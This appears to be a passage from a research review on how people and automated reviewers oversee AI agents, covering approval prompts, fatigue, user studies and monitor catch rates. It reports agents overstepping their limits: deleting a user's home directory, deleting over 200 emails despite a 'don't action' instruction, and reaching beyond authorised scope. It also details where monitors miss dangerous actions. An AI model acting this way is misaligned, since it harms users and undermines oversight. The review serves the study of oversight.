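Harmless requests can look alarming. In another of their examples, a user asked OpenAI's agent Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a dense script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched for the result. It also included an option to let Codex run sed -i, a general command for editing files, without asking again, which would cover far more than this one change.

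*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, reports that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user very little information. Written plans and previews of file changes are much more informative, but products use them for approving plans and edits, not individual commands.

### Reports of damaged files

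Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that had as yet caused no known damage.

Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of these, the agent's actions ran with automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not give the user enough information, with some cases involving both. The approval step therefore failed more often because the user was not asked than because the user misjudged a request. Zhong and colleagues think the two problems are connected, since repeated uninformative prompts give people a reason to switch prompts off.

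One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home directory, because an unquoted ~ in a command stands for that directory. A reviewer who knew the file's name could easily have thought the command was correct. In 40% of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, the user permanently lost at least some data.

These reports can't provide a catch rate because they leave out most of the errors that people caught. A refused command does no damage, so its user has nothing to report. The reported cases also have several causes. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 and weaknesses in the surrounding program to 218, so better prompts alone would not have prevented many of them.

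### How often people approve, and how often they are asked

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's first article on its automated reviewer, and 97% according to its August 2026 article. Neither figure measures what share of the agent's bad requests users caught. The acceptance rate might have risen because users grew more fatigued or because the agent improved and made fewer bad requests.

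The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents in plan mode, where it studies the project and writes down what it intends to do before editing anything. People evidently do refuse when they have something readable to judge and the decision seems worth making. But rejecting a plan often just means asking for a different one, since the option in the prompt is "No, keep planning". The 39% therefore doesn't measure how often people veto dangerous actions, and the gap between the rejection rates for plans and commands doesn't measure how many bad commands they miss.

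Many users have reduced the number of approval prompts they see. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. About 5% of users allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or run other commands. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed.

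The 97% approval rate excludes commands that ran under these rules. If the rules mainly remove routine commands, the remaining prompts should be more questionable than average, and we would expect people to refuse more of them, which makes the 97% rate look somewhat worse.

People who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with about 750 sessions of experience. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (periods from when the agent starts working until it stops) in which the user interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching and stepping in.

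The interruptions do not show that users catch dangerous actions. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping an agent that has misunderstood the task is useful, but a deletion may finish in less than a second, before the user can interrupt.

### What programmers say about their own care

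Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests," one interviewee said. Another said they often approved without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

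About 77% of respondents said they check more carefully when an agent requests permission to write, delete or gain greater privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. One interviewee described an agent that requested permission to delete a computer's C drive. This person questions such requests and prefers to carry out any justified deletions personally.

Saving attention for risky requests is sensible, but it depends on people reading every request well enough to notice which ones are risky. Someone who approves by default may not read that closely.

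The survey probably makes people look more careful than they are, because respondents described their own behaviour. A third admitted to becoming less careful, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher. They also recruited through their own contacts and online communities, which may have attracted people with strong views about permissions.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as reading secrets or running destructive commands. It found that 64% often approved requests for at least one type without close review. The figure was still 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Checking the code does not replace checking the commands, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

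Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Other differences between the groups could still explain the result, so it does not show that awareness makes people careless.

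Developers who compared the old and new versions of the code line by line, however, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review. This may be because the comparison gave them something concrete to check, or because careful developers are more likely both to compare versions and to review actions closely.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's August 2026 article includes a direct measurement of the catch rate. A research company hired 1,053 paid testers to do programming tasks with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved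 it.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, a second model that allows or blocks an agent's actions, and it stopped 937, or 89.0%. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people refused 6 that the reviewer had allowed. The rest of the table follows from these numbers:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
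|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the automated reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is only about half a percentage point more than the automated reviewer would have stopped alone.

The gain was small partly because the testers caught few dangerous commands, and partly because they tended to miss the same ones as the reviewer. They refused 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If their refusals had been unrelated to the reviewer's decisions, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, instead of 6. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognise as dangerous.

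People also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% of those that appeared early in a session to about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but so could complacency, because by then a tester had seen at least 50 presumably harmless requests. The article doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous commands was random. If fast, careless testers reached 50 prompts more often, part of the decline would reflect which testers remained rather than a change in anyone's attention.

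People missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue cannot be the main reason for the low catch rate. Showing fewer prompts might help less than the decline over a session suggests, unless people also have more reason to look at each one.

### Was the test fair to the people?

Anthropic sells Claude Code and wanted to replace manual approval with its own reviewer, so it had an interest in this result. The article does not list the dangerous commands. If they resembled the commands Anthropic built its reviewer to block, the test would have favoured the reviewer. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that an automated check is better than constant prompts, but he pointed out in a blog post that the reviewer still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

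The testers may also have had too little reason to care. They were not working on their own projects, and a disaster in a temporary test environment would not have affected them. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, which is reasonable. The testers also had to judge commands in an unfamiliar setting, whereas a programmer working on a real project would know which database holds the customers' records and which is disposable.

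The testers' level of skill is not entirely clear. The article calls them professional testers, but its chart caption, as Willison reproduces it, calls them developers. Someone who tests software for a living may rarely use a command line and might not recognise a destructive command.

Other features of the experiment should have made the testers more careful than usual. They knew they were being evaluated, and the dangerous commands were easy to recognize as dangerous. But such commands were much rarer than in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, which may partly explain why the testers caught a smaller share of them than the volunteers in that experiment did.

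The most important missing figure is the testers' false veto rate. If they refused 3% of ordinary requests, as Claude Code's users do, they were about four and a half times as likely to refuse a dangerous one, so they could partly tell the two apart. If they refused 13% of ordinary requests, their refusals were little better than random. The article also omits the automated reviewer's false veto rate in these sessions, although an earlier test measured it on other actions.

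None of these objections seems large enough to reverse the result. If programmers working on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch 41%, still less than half the reviewer's rate. The experiment is good evidence that people who click through prompts in the usual way catch few dangerous commands, though it is poor evidence about someone who stops to examine a single important command on a system they know well.

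### How the automated reviewer decides

In Anthropic's auto mode, the automated reviewer replaces most prompts. A fast check first gives a yes or no, with a bias towards blocking. If the answer is to block, the model reviews the same information again and reasons before it decides. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the reviewer to a bad decision. People who approve prompts do see the agent's description of a command, and they may be relying on it.

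In Anthropic's first test, on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the reviewer mistakenly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Even at this low rate, most of its vetoes could be mistakes, because dangerous actions are rare too. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous and the reviewer caught 83% of those, it would block about 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones out of every 10,000. The mistakes would be fairly minor, because the agent normally tries another approach and the user can approve a blocked action.

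The 83% comes from a test on 52 real cases of overreach, in which an agent went beyond what the user had asked for or authorised. The reviewer missed about nine (17%), and with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The reviewer also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere. Anthropic later improved it with help from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, and the miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The catch rate evidently depends a good deal on the kind of danger, so the 89% from the experiment should not be read as a general figure.

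In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history. The reviewer could take the request as permission, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything.

The user has an advantage here because they know what they meant. Some of the 52 cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so people had caught at least some real overreach. Anthropic doesn't say whether those cases included any of the nine that the reviewer missed. If they did, people and the reviewer would complement each other better in real work than the experiment's table suggests.

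*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) supports this diagnosis. It tested the automated reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, Alibaba's agent, on 128 tasks with a known set of permitted targets, such as the jobs the agent could cancel. The reviewers did better when they were told explicitly what the user had authorised.

### Manual and automatic review in ordinary use

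Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026, using sessions that its safety systems had flagged and whose users had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The agent caused serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

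Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill, in their tasks or in the value of the systems they worked on. Anthropic also used only flagged sessions, which could create a difference by itself. Suppose each mode had 50 sessions with serious accidents, but the safety systems flagged 800 manual sessions and 2,000 automatic ones. The accident rates among flagged sessions would be about 6.3% and 2.5%, even though the number of accident sessions was the same.

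Manual mode applies broad rules that let commands run without a prompt, whereas auto mode suspends the broadest ones. Some of the harmful actions in the manual sessions may therefore have run without anyone seeing a request. That would still be a failure of manual approval as people use it, but the remedy would be narrower rules rather than closer reading of requests.

The comparison agrees with the experiment and has the advantage of coming from real work. On its own it would be weak evidence that the automated reviewer prevents harm, and it doesn't provide a precise estimate of how much.

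### What is left for the person to review

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. According to Anthropic's documentation, current versions of Claude Code start most interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan. Users still get an approval request for any command they have told Claude Code to ask about. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

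These requests should contain a larger share of dangerous actions than ordinary prompts, so people have more reason to check them. But they also let a careless person approve commands that the reviewer blocked. In the experiment, people approved 800 of the 937 commands that the reviewer blocked, without knowing about its decision. A warning would probably have made them more careful, but Anthropic did not test this.

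The documentation states that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Anthropic advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers use). It wrote in its first article on the reviewer that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

This advice makes sense if the person knows the system and reviews only a few important actions, so that each one gets real attention. The company's own experiment, in which people stopped only one dangerous command in seven, did not test that situation. But high stakes do not guarantee careful review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, they reported approving requests without close review more often than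 the other developers did.

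## Users checking an AI assistant's actions and finished work

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to suggest which messages in her email inbox to archive or delete. Her instruction ended "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent started deleting messages. *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that it deleted more than 200.

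Yue saw what was happening and typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" on her phone. Unlike most testers in the coding experiment, she had recognised the error and tried to veto it, but her messages did not work and she had to run to the computer to stop the agent.

The likely cause is compaction. A language model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session reaches the limit, the agent replaces older messages with a summary. Çıtak reports that the summary left out Yue's instruction. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* presents this as Yue's belief, not an established fact. Landymore's *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* reports that when Yue later asked whether the agent remembered her instruction, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." That answer is weak evidence against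 the compaction explanation, because Yue's question had just reminded the agent of the instruction.

PC Gamer quotes a user who said that the single word "stop" would have halted the agent. Yue's screenshots show several longer versions of the command but never the word alone. If the user is right, OpenClaw had a working stop command, but someone in a hurry could easily miss it.

Yue had tried the same instruction for weeks on a small test inbox, and the agent had obeyed it. She wrote afterwards that she "got overconfident." This looks like complacency, but the test was also a poor guide. If compaction caused the failure, the test could not have exposed the problem, because a small inbox would never have triggered compaction.

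### A request to ask first is not an approval step

Yue's instruction was only text in the conversation, so it worked only if the model followed it. In a real approval step, the software that carries out the agent's actions holds each one until a person approves it, even if the model has lost the instruction. After the deletions, the agent wrote a new rule in its memory against bulk changes to email without approval. That rule may survive compaction better, but it too works only if the model follows it.

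*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a way to enforce users' permission rules. A program intercepts every call the agent makes to its tools, such as an email service, and can pass the call on, ask the user, or block it. To apply a rule like "never delete anything", the program needs a record of which tools delete things, so a language model reads each tool's name and description and labels what it does.

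The labels were often but not always right. Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action on 120 tools. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Asking the user about uncertain cases cut the share missed to 11% but raised the share wrongly stopped to 7%. Yan did not test tools with deliberately misleading descriptions, and concludes that the labelling is too unreliable to protect users by itself. An enforced approval step therefore still works when an instruction is forgotten, but it can let through an action that the software has mislabelled. Giving the agent read-only access to the inbox would avoid that problem, but the user would then have to delete the messages.

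### People who supervised a day of actions

Yan then tested how well 113 Americans who did not work in software used such controls. Each supervised an agent through the same scripted day, in which it sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. The agent proposed 18 actions, 11 of which the tasks required. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a budget.

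One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. For a second group of 44, an automated reviewer allowed eight of the required actions and asked the person about the other ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach. A third group of 35 first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

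The people who decided on every action stopped 59.6% of the overreach but refused only 5.9% of the actions the task required. The group with the automated reviewer stopped 53.9%, and the group with standing rules stopped 39.6%.

Approval rates varied widely between actions. The table gives the share of people who approved each action when the software asked them. For the last column, the software asked only people whose own rule was "ask".

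| Overreach action | Approved every action themselves | Automated reviewer first | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
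| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

Yan counts the airport call as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but few people would consider it a mistake, and a traveller might welcome it. Excluding it raises the first group's catch rate from 59.6% to about 68%. Some participants may also have wanted the insurance. The 59.6% therefore measures how often people refused things they hadn't asked for, and some of the approvals were probably sensible.

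### Why standing rules stopped less

After statistical adjustment, standing rules stopped about 20 percentage points less overreach than approving every action, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 32 points. Yan added some people to the standing-rules group later, without random assignment, but the gap among people assigned at random was 25 points.

Standing rules prevent overreach in advance only if people are willing to choose "never". The 35 participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. They faced 245 cases of overreach in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 run. The software asked them about the other 199, and they approved 133, which was most of the 148 cases that went ahead.

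"Ask" was a reasonable choice for three of the four kinds of action. The agent needed to spend money on the airport ride but not on the lounge pass, so neither "allow" nor "never" would have suited both. For private information, however, both of the agent's proposals overreached, so "never" would have blocked them without hindering the task. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", though they could not know what the agent would propose.

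The higher approval rate among people with standing rules is harder to explain. They approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% for people who decided on everything. Part of the difference arises because people strongly opposed to a kind of action could choose "never" and avoid seeing those requests. But that can't fully explain it, because 60% of the overreach in this group went ahead even when counting everything their rules blocked automatically. Perhaps people who had told the agent to ask took each request as a sign that it was behaving properly, but this is a guess, since Yan did not collect people's reasons.

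Some approvals also contradicted what people had said shortly before. In 56 cases, a participant had said in a questionnaire that the agent should never take a certain kind of action, but had then written an "ask" rule that covered it. Participants approved 24 of these actions. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or found it easier to reject an action in principle than when the agent was waiting for an answer.

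Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, and their ratings did not differ reliably between groups. An agent that often checks with people can apparently make them feel in control without protecting them better.

These participants wrote their rules before they had seen any requests, and the study took about 11 minutes. Many programmers who regularly get approval prompts have instead written rules that let commands run without approval. People who begin with "ask" may therefore switch to "allow" when they tire of the requests, but the study was too short to show this.

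### Why these users caught more than the coding testers

The 59.6% catch rate is more than four times the 13.6% that Anthropic measured for dangerous coding commands. The wording of the requests probably explains some of the gap. Yan's participants saw plain descriptions such as "Read your private messages", while Anthropic's testers had to work out what a command would do.

Yan's participants also had only one task, which Yan described to them as making decisions "like supervising a new assistant". The testers were busy with programming tasks when the prompts interrupted them. Refusing also had no downside for Yan's participants, because the scripted day continued anyway.

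The small number of requests in Yan's study probably mattered less, because the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Yan's participants answered at most 18 requests, while some testers saw more than 50.

Bad requests were also far more common in Yan's study, where seven of the 18 actions were overreach, whereas Willison notes that each tester saw a single planted command. People who see several suspicious requests within minutes have good reason to stay alert. Yet within Yan's study, a higher share of bad requests did not improve detection. When the automated reviewer forwarded only ten requests, seven of them bad, people stopped slightly less of the overreach than those who saw all 18 actions. The share of bad requests may affect detection a great deal when errors are very rare but little once they are common.

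The experiment by Hossain and colleagues fits this pattern. Half of all requests were unsafe, but people with an ordinary prompt stopped only 45% of the unsafe ones. They took a median of 16 seconds over each decision, about twice the average in Yan's group that decided on everything, but the extra time could not make up for evidence missing from the prompt. Even people who could read a full log of the agent's earlier steps approved 29 of the 80 requests (36%) that were dangerous only because of those steps. They approved 10 of the 40 requests (25%) where the danger was visible in the request itself.

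These comparisons suggest that participants in Yan's study had favourable conditions, with clear requests and no other work. Real users would have their own money and messages at stake, which should make them more careful, but they would be doing something else when the request arrived.

### Silent defects in finished code

Many users let an agent finish and then check the result. They don't have to judge each action, but nothing tells them where in the result to look. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python.

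Each participant completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent that changed the code directly. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke one of the written requirements but passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent for as long as they liked.

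In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds. The agent's version ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. They made at least one check beyond the required one in 65 of the 71 cases, but many of those checks could not have found the defect.

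| How far participants got | Cases, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects in other ways, which brings the total to 28. The largest drop-off was between participants making some check and making a relevant one. Participants often reran an existing example, or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. The agent's answer is poor evidence, since the same model wrote the code. In five cases, participants had the evidence on the screen but did not recognize what it meant.

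The defects also differed greatly in difficulty. Participants fixed the refund error in 9 of 12 cases, but the scheduling error in only 1 of 12. In the scheduling task, the code wrongly merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended. The 39% is an average over these six defects, so a different selection could easily have produced 20% or 60%.

Knowing the programming language seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This agrees with the medical experiments, in which training in the specialty seemed to protect doctors better than a course on AI did.

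### Confidence and time as signs of checking

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met every requirement. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they had failed to fix a silent defect. The average rating in the first half of the session was nearly the same whether they had fixed the defect (4.30) or not (4.12). Seeing their results halfway through did not make their ratings more accurate in the second half.

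A manager would therefore learn very little by asking reviewers whether they are sure, probably because people judge their work by the checks they ran, and a passed check reassures them even if it couldn't have detected an error. One participant recalled that when the tests passed, "I assumed the solution was correct".

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost one point more thorough for the defect they fixed. But they gave these ratings afterwards, so finding the bug may have made them feel more thorough.

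The time participants spent on a task was the clearest sign of whether they had caught a silent defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. This difference exaggerates the value of slow checking, because the longer average includes time spent on repairs. Time was also a poor guide to which tasks people got right. Participants averaged 8.7 minutes on the scheduling task and nearly always missed its defect, but they averaged only 6.1 minutes on the refund task, where they usually succeeded. A very quick review is therefore a warning sign, but people can still miss the error when they take longer.

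Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded eye movements, heart rate and typing. Participants who fixed a defect spent 62% of the task not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% for those who didn't. Neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably separated success from failure, so these two measures would give software little basis for detecting an inattentive reviewer.

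### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

An obvious mistake seems to make people check the agent's next piece of work more closely. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure briefly restores people's attention and that a single success undoes the effect.

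This finding would be important if it held up, but the 1 of 11 comes from only six people. The 95% confidence interval, which assumes the 11 cases are independent, runs from near zero to 41%. The drop to 9% is also odd because participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure. If the effect of the failure had merely worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%. The difference between 50% and 9% remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but chance probably made it look larger than it is.

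Showing participants their own mistakes may have had a more lasting effect. After three tasks, the researchers told them which of their solutions had worked. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks as often as before, but targeted them better and understood the results better. Every participant received this feedback, so practice could also explain the improvement.

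### A clearer record of a web agent's work

If people check the wrong things, a better record of the agent's actions might direct them to the right ones. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that uses a web browser. The agent records its work as a long list of steps with screenshots.

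In a first study, 12 employees of a technology company gave the agent several tasks. One was to find out how much a family would save at an aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of those six users noticed.

A second study compared three kinds of summary. People recognised wrong answers 39% of the time when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so these figures are only a rough guide. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's method had seemed reasonable ("I think the overall process looks quite reasonable"). But an agent can follow a sensible plan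 and still read the wrong price, and a summary of the plan won't show that mistake.

The researchers then built a new version around the list of requirements and assumptions. It marked whether the agent had met each requirement and linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the old record and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

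| | Old record | New record |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when they found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when they accepted a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Participants made two more correct judgements out of 48 with the new record than with the old one. The breakdown of the results implies that they gained accuracy by rejecting fewer right answers, not by finding more errors. They rejected two right answers with the old record and none with the new one, but recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each record.

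The new record therefore saved time but made users' confidence a weaker sign of whether an answer was right. With the old record, people who accepted an answer were clearly less sure when it was wrong than when it was right. With the new record, that difference disappeared. There were only 11 missed errors with each version, so the size of the change is very uncertain. The direction is still worrying, because a user who is confident in a wrong answer will probably act on it rather than look again or ask a colleague.

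The checklist's design may explain this. The researchers based its marks on the agent's own account of its work, so if the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the participant saw a green tick. The list was easier to read than the old record, but it provided no independent evidence. As with the citations in the dermatology experiment, the material that helped people check an answer also made some wrong answers more convincing.

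Better information does not always have this effect. Hossain and colleagues found that people's confidence matched their accuracy more closely when they saw a full log than when they saw an ordinary prompt. But a separate monitor produced that log, without relying on the agent's account of its actions.

### Approval before an action or review after it

None of these experiments tested people on the same errors before and after an action, so they can't show which kind of check works better. When people checked actions beforehand, they stopped 60% of the bad ones in Yan's study and 45% in Hossain's. When people checked afterwards, they fixed 39% of the silent defects and recognised 54% of the web agent's wrong answers. The rates varied much more within each study than between the two kinds of check. Yan's participants refused the airport call 12% of the time and the public post 79% of the time,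 and Dissanayake's fixed between 8% and 75% of the defects, depending on the task. How easily people can see an error seems to matter more than whether they check before or after the action.

The two kinds of check also suit different errors. Reviewing finished work is the better way to find out whether a result is correct. A user asked to approve an edit to a billing program can learn almost nothing from the request about whether the new code will handle refunds, but can try the code once it exists. Approval beforehand is better for stopping actions the user doesn't want at all, such as a public post, which people may read before the user deletes it.

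Users should therefore decide when to check an action partly by whether they can undo it. Salerno and colleagues found that software practitioners already think about permissions this way, considering whether they can reverse an action and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. Magentic-UI requests approval before irreversible actions and leaves the rest for the user to review at the end.

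For actions that users can undo, Yan suggests a short countdown during which they can cancel. The agent would go ahead if the user did nothing, so a distracted user would stop few actions but could still undo a mistake. The cancel button would have to work even when the model ignores its instructions, unlike Yue's messages to OpenClaw.

Reading private information is easy to misclassify as reversible, because it changes nothing in the user's accounts. Yan's participants could not have made their bank transactions private again once the agent had read them. Reviewing the finished budget would not necessarily have revealed the problem, since the budget might have looked good.

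Review at the end can also come too late for work that the agent could easily have undone earlier. If the agent misreads a requirement in its second step, everything built on that step may need replacing, so the timing of confirmation requests during a long task also matters. Users of Magentic-UI wanted to go back to the faulty step, correct it and let the agent continue from there, but they first had to find that step in a long record. Several said that it was hard to return to a task they had not been watching.

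## Changes to the approval step that have been tested

Attempts to improve human review have had mixed results. Confidence ratings raised doctors' scores, but holding pilots accountable made no significant difference. A clearer record of a web agent's work saved reviewers time but did not help them find more errors. Other changes alter how often and when reviewers are asked for approval, how many errors they expect to find, and whether they form an opinion before seeing the machine's answer.

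### Asking less often

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Emre Turan simulates how approval fatigue affects the best number of requests to send to a reviewer. An automated filter gives each action a risk score, sends those above a threshold to a person and lets the rest run. The simulated person stops every dangerous action among the first C requests. After that, the chance of stopping one falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. For request number n, the chance is

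r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

If C is 25, the reviewer stops all dangerous actions up to request 25, 60% of them at request 45 and 20%, the floor, at request 65.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a coding agent might take. Turan labelled 83 of them dangerous, meaning that they needed approval or should have been blocked. The table compares sending every action to the person with sending only the share that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

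| Requests before fatigue (C) | Best share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, asking for approval less often helps only if the filter drops requests that are more likely to be safe than the rest. Even the most tired reviewer stops one dangerous action in five, so dropping requests at random would let more dangerous actions through.

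Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it on real reviewers. The simulation therefore shows that more oversight could make a system less safe, but not whether this happens in practice or how many requests it would take. The catch rate of Anthropic's coding testers also fell, which is consistent with the curve. But Turan's simulated reviewer starts with a catch rate of 100%, whereas the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Reviewers like them would still miss most dangerous commands if fatigue were prevented.

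Yan's experiment tested the idea more directly. People who received 10 requests caught no more overreach than people who received 18. This doesn't contradict the model, since 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone.

Asking for approval less often lets some dangerous actions run without review. Turan's filter, a language model, could avoid missing dangerous actions only by also sending the person nearly all the safe ones. People may also disagree about where to set the threshold. When Turan had a language model label the 125 actions as three kinds of reviewer, the "cautious" one called 45 safe and the "pragmatic" one called 87 safe. Real people might differ more or less than these simulated reviewers.

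### Choosing the moment to ask

An agent can also ask less often by having the user check several steps at once. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied where to put these checks in a long task. They first watched eight people supervise existing agents. When the final result was wrong, the participants usually checked the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid everything from that point.

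Their model assigns a time to each part of this routine and a probability of success to each of the agent's steps. It then works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoints that minimise the expected total time. Frequent checks waste time when the work is right, but if checks are infrequent, the agent builds more on each mistake before anyone notices.

For example, suppose a task has eight steps of 20 seconds each, and the agent makes its only mistake in step 2. If the user checks at the end, the agent carries out eight steps and then repeats steps 2 to 8, which takes 300 seconds in total. If the user also checks after step 4, the agent repeats only steps 2 to 4 before continuing, for a total of 220 seconds. The extra check saves 80 seconds, minus the time the user spends on it. If the mistake is in step 8, the extra check saves nothing.

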